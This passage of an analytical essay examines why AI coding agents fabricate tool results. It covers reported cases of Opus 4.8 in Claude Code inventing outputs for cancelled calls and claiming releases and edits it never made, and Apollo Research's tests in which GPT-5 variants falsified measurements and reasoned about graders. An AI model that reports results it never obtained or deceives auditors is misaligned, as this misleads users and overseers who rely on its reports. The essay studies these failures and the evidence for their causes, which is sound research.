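He attributes this to Anthropic training the newer models in Claude Code or something similar. Claude Code silently discards unknown fields, so a call with an invented field would still work there. If the training environment did the same, a rollout with such a call could earn full reward, and nothing would discourage the mistake.

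There is good evidence that the difference between the models is learned, because the problem appeared with newer models in the same harness. The evidence that this particular reinforcement-learning environment caused it is much weaker, because supervised fine-tuning on many Claude Code runs might have the same effect without any reward. Ronacher acknowledges that outsiders can't know what Anthropic's reinforcement-learning environments contain.

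Invented fields are not fabrication as defined here, because the model makes no false claim about what it did. But a study of fabrication could use the same method, changing only the model or one setting at a time.

### Reports of invented results in Claude Code

Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on May 28, 2026, and within days Claude Code users were complaining that it reported results from tools that had not run. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (yurukusa, 2026), written by a pseudonymous Claude Code user, collects the complaints and links most of them to cancelled tool calls.

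Claude Code can run several tool calls at once. If one failed, the software cancelled the others in the batch and returned either nothing or a cancellation notice for them. Opus 4.8 then sometimes made up plausible output for the cancelled calls. According to one report, it also made up an instruction from the user. Some users said the problem stopped when they switched back to Opus 4.7.

These accounts are second-hand and don't include a count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong. The author also sells a handbook about false success claims by coding agents, which is some reason for caution in judging how common the problem is.

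Anthropic soon changed Claude Code so that a failed shell command no longer cancels the rest of its batch, according to the June 2 entry in its changelog (Anthropic, 2026). *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.161* (Ishikawa, 2026) attributes the change to that version and describes it as an improvement in robustness. Neither source connects the change to fabrication.

The change works as a rough natural experiment. If cancelled batches were the only trigger, reports from newer versions should have stopped. They continued, according to *Two unrelated Claude Code Opus 4.8 failures hit the same week* (Yurukusa, 2026). On June 10, a user checked a session's raw log and found no record of a tool call that the model claimed to have made. On June 12, a user of version 2.1.173 reported that the model claimed to have created a software release and edited files, again with no matching calls in the log.

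In another reported case, a user asked about flight prices, and Opus 4.8 quoted $891 per person before the search had returned anything. The search then gave about $645. This case doesn't seem to involve cancellation either, so cancelled batches are at most one of several triggers.

Cancellation alone also can't explain why the complaints centered on Opus 4.8, since users had complained about cancelled batches with earlier models in Claude Code. The new model may have been more likely to make up the missing results, or something else in the software may have changed at the same time.

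There is a precedent for a software cause. After earlier complaints about the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic found problems in the product and its prompts. One bug, which affected only stale sessions, had passed code reviews, automated tests and use by the company's own staff. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm it.

### Separating a software fault from a learned habit

Switching from Opus 4.8 to Opus 4.7 may change the system prompt and effort level as well as the model, so it may not be a clean test. On the day it released Opus 4.8, Anthropic made a shorter system prompt the default in Claude Code for most models, but not for Opus 4.7 or earlier. Opus 4.8 also defaulted to high effort.

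Comparing sessions from before and after the release is also complicated because Anthropic turned on streaming tool execution for all users on the same day. That feature had previously depended on a flag, and the change could plausibly affect when results reach the model.

A proper test would run both models with both prompts at the same effort level, and vary whether a failed call cancels its batch. The table shows hypothetical rates at which a model invents output after one call in a batch fails.

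| Model | System prompt | Failure cancels the batch | Other calls return their results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Long | 2% | 1% |
| Opus 4.7 | Short | 3% | 1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Long | 9% | 2% |
| Opus 4.8 | Short | 12% | 2% |

With these numbers, a user who switched from Opus 4.8 to Opus 4.7 would see fabrication fall from 12% to 2% and might credit the whole improvement to the model. When both models use the short prompt, changing the model accounts for 9 of the 10 points, and the prompt accounts for the other one. Keeping Opus 4.8 but changing the software so that it no longer cancels batches also lowers the rate by 10 points.

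The software and the model would then both contribute to the fabrication. The software returns an empty result, and Opus 4.8 is more likely than Opus 4.7 to fill it with invented content. Anthropic could fix the immediate problem in the software, but Opus 4.8 might still invent content when another harness returns an empty result.

Individual users could carry out much of this test. Claude Code lets them write hooks, small programs that run at set points in a session. Since April 2026, a hook has been able to replace any tool's output before the model reads it. A researcher could use one to substitute an empty result or a cancellation notice at the same point in each task. Distinguishing a 12% rate from a 3% rate with 80% power would take only about 130 runs for each combination. Yurukusa recommends Opus 4.7 as a precaution but acknowledges having no controlled test of whether it helps.

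If Opus 4.8 still fabricated more with everything else equal, that would be strong evidence of a learned habit. It would not show whether Opus 4.8 learned it from examples or rewards.

### What open weights make possible

A researcher who runs a model on their own computer can see the entire prompt and control when the software changes. They can also remove the chat template, make the model continue from any point in a transcript, and compare the probabilities it assigns to a false report and an honest one.

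A researcher could test Transluce's idea about discarded reasoning directly by running the same conversations twice on an open reasoning model, once keeping the reasoning from earlier turns and once deleting it. After each answer, the user would ask how the model had arrived at it. If the model invented far fewer programs and laptops when it could still read its earlier reasoning, that would support the idea, and the test would require no training. Ronacher's result is a reason to check this rather than assume it, because deleting earlier reasoning reduced the errors he was studying.

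Final weights alone don't show when a habit arose. To find out, outsiders need a model family such as Tülu 3 or OLMo 3, whose developers also release earlier checkpoints and training data.

However, open models with this much documentation are usually not the ones that prompted the complaints. Even if a careful study of Tülu 3 showed that supervised fine-tuning led it to invent tool results, Opus 4.8 might have learned to do so because a grader rewarded it during training.

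### A version of GPT-5 without safety training

Some outside groups get access that the public doesn't. OpenAI let Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, evaluate GPT-5 before its release. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* includes results for a "helpful-only" version, which usually means one without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

Apollo used 24 test environments to measure covert actions, which are deceptive acts such as breaking an explicit promise not to use a forbidden tool. One environment tests behavior close to fabrication as defined here. The model takes measurements with a tool and reports them to an auditor, and an honest report could lead regulators to shut the organization down. A model that reports a different value is claiming a tool result it never received.

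Apollo ran this test with an ordinary goal in the system prompt and with a stronger one, along the lines of "nothing else matters".

| Measure | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5, helpful-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, average of 24 environments | 5.12% | 2.46% | 28.36% |
| False measurement, ordinary goal | 0% | 3% | 93% |
| False measurement, strong goal | 1% | 21% | 99% |
| Repeated the falsehood in the audit, strong goal | 1% | 18% | 99% |

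The helpful-only version of GPT-5 took covert actions 11.5 times as often as the released version. This comparison is much more informative than the one with o3, because the two versions presumably share most of their training. It suggests that GPT-5's non-safety training left it quite prone to deception and that safety training suppressed most of this tendency. Like OpenAI's results from training against scheming, this result is evidence against the broad claim that training on a safety policy makes models more deceptive.

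The size of the difference may partly reflect a helpful-only model's tendency to do what its prompt asks, since the prompt here gives it a goal that a false report would serve. A coding agent that invents test results after a crash usually has no such goal. No-tool probes would be a useful addition, because if both versions of GPT-5 invented results equally often on them, safety training would not explain how often the model fabricates in ordinary use.

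The comparison also doesn't show which training stage produced the 26-point difference. OpenAI could produce a helpful-only model by skipping some fine-tuning examples, by changing the rewards, or by training away the refusals afterwards. The difference would mean something slightly different under each method.

An average rate of covert action can hide differences between specific behaviors. o3 took covert actions about twice as often as GPT-5 overall, yet it almost never falsified a measurement, while GPT-5 did so in 21% of runs with the strong goal. In one case, GPT-5 reported a temperature for a "backup refrigerator" that the task never mentioned. OpenAI's training with broken tools would not necessarily have prevented this, because the measurement tool works.

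Reported rates also depend on how deception is defined. After Apollo adopted a stricter definition for an impossible coding task, the covert-action rate in that environment fell from 57% to 2.1%. That drop alone lowers an average over 24 environments by about 2.3 percentage points, nearly as much as GPT-5's entire rate. An outsider who sees only the average can't tell whether the definition or the model's behavior changed.

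Apollo also found that GPT-5 reasoned about how the environment would be graded in 48.0% of all samples and 72.4% of samples with a covert action. This would be expected if reinforcement learning had trained the model to pursue the grader's approval. It could also be that models are more likely to deceive in environments with conspicuous graders. For a related measure, awareness of being tested for alignment, Apollo found that the apparent relationship with covert actions mostly disappeared within individual environments.

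### What developers disclose about origins

System cards report many measurements of honesty but rarely explain where dishonesty came from. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 describes the model's training after pretraining as "substantial post-training and fine-tuning". Anthropic has some of the checkpoints needed to compare training stages, because it saves snapshots throughout training and has a helpful-only version, but the published results come from the final snapshot unless stated otherwise.

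The Opus 4.8 card describes honesty in agentic work as "markedly improved", and Anthropic's launch announcement called honesty one of the model's most prominent improvements. Anthropic's leading example is that the model is less likely than earlier ones to keep quiet about flawed code. A model can get better at that and worse at handling an empty tool result, so these claims don't contradict the complaints from Claude Code users. The card also labels two of its five examples of the model's shortcomings as a researcher "Fabrication".

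In a later card, Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often goes along with system prompts that ask it to state something it knows is false. This identifies a trigger in deployment but doesn't explain what in training made the model more susceptible to it.

Developers sometimes name a cause, as Anthropic did for credential guessing and OpenAI did for GPT-5.1's calculator habit, but outsiders have to take these explanations largely on trust.

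In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. It is not yet clear whether those evaluators will see intermediate checkpoints. If they can test only finished models, they will face much the same problem Transluce faced with the o-series and GPT models.

### Recreating a suspected cause

When outsiders suspect that part of a training environment, such as an answer-only grader, causes fabrication, they can recreate that part and train one copy of an open model with it and another without it.

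In the closest existing example, Yin and colleagues' tool training made a small Qwen model far more likely to invent missing tools. Reinforcement learning of roughly the kind Transluce suspected can therefore produce roughly the behavior it saw in o3. This makes the explanation for o3 more credible, but it doesn't show that OpenAI used a similar reward or that the reward caused o3's behavior.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how far a successful replication can go. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer used an answer-only grader. The replication suggests that a model trained with one has a 90% chance of fabricating noticeably. A model trained without one has a 40% chance of doing so for other reasons. After seeing the closed model fabricate, the outsider should put the chance that the developer used such a grader at

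(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.49

The probability rises from 30% to 49%. Repeating the replication on ten more open models would make the 90% figure more certain, but the probability would stay close to 49%. Outsiders would learn more from two sentences by the developer about its graders.

Researchers can learn more from a replication by comparing patterns of fabrication instead of overall rates. Suppose the recreated environment makes an open model fabricate about emails, which its grader can't check, but not about tests, which it can. If the closed model shows the same pattern, the match is less likely to be a coincidence. The 40% in the calculation would shrink, because other causes would seldom produce that pattern.

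A failed replication is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the open model may be too small, may start with different tendencies, or may never produce a false report for the grader to reward.

### Disclosures that would settle the question

Outsiders don't need a developer's weights or its full training data to decide between the main explanations. These disclosures would be enough in many cases:

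- Fabrication rates for the base model and for the checkpoint after each training stage, on the same no-tool probes and injected faults, with the number of prompts and the rules for grading them.
- Whether the graders for tool-using tasks read the log or only the final report, and how much reward the model got for admitting failure.
- Whether training included missing, broken or simulated tools, and whether the loss mask covered tool results.
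- The result of retraining with a suspected cause removed, and how many training runs it rests on.
- For deployed agents, a dated list of changes to the system prompt and harness for each model, and session logs that include cancelled calls.

Fabrication rates for each training stage would be the most useful. Publishing them would reveal no training data, and the developer could measure them by running one set of tests on its saved checkpoints.
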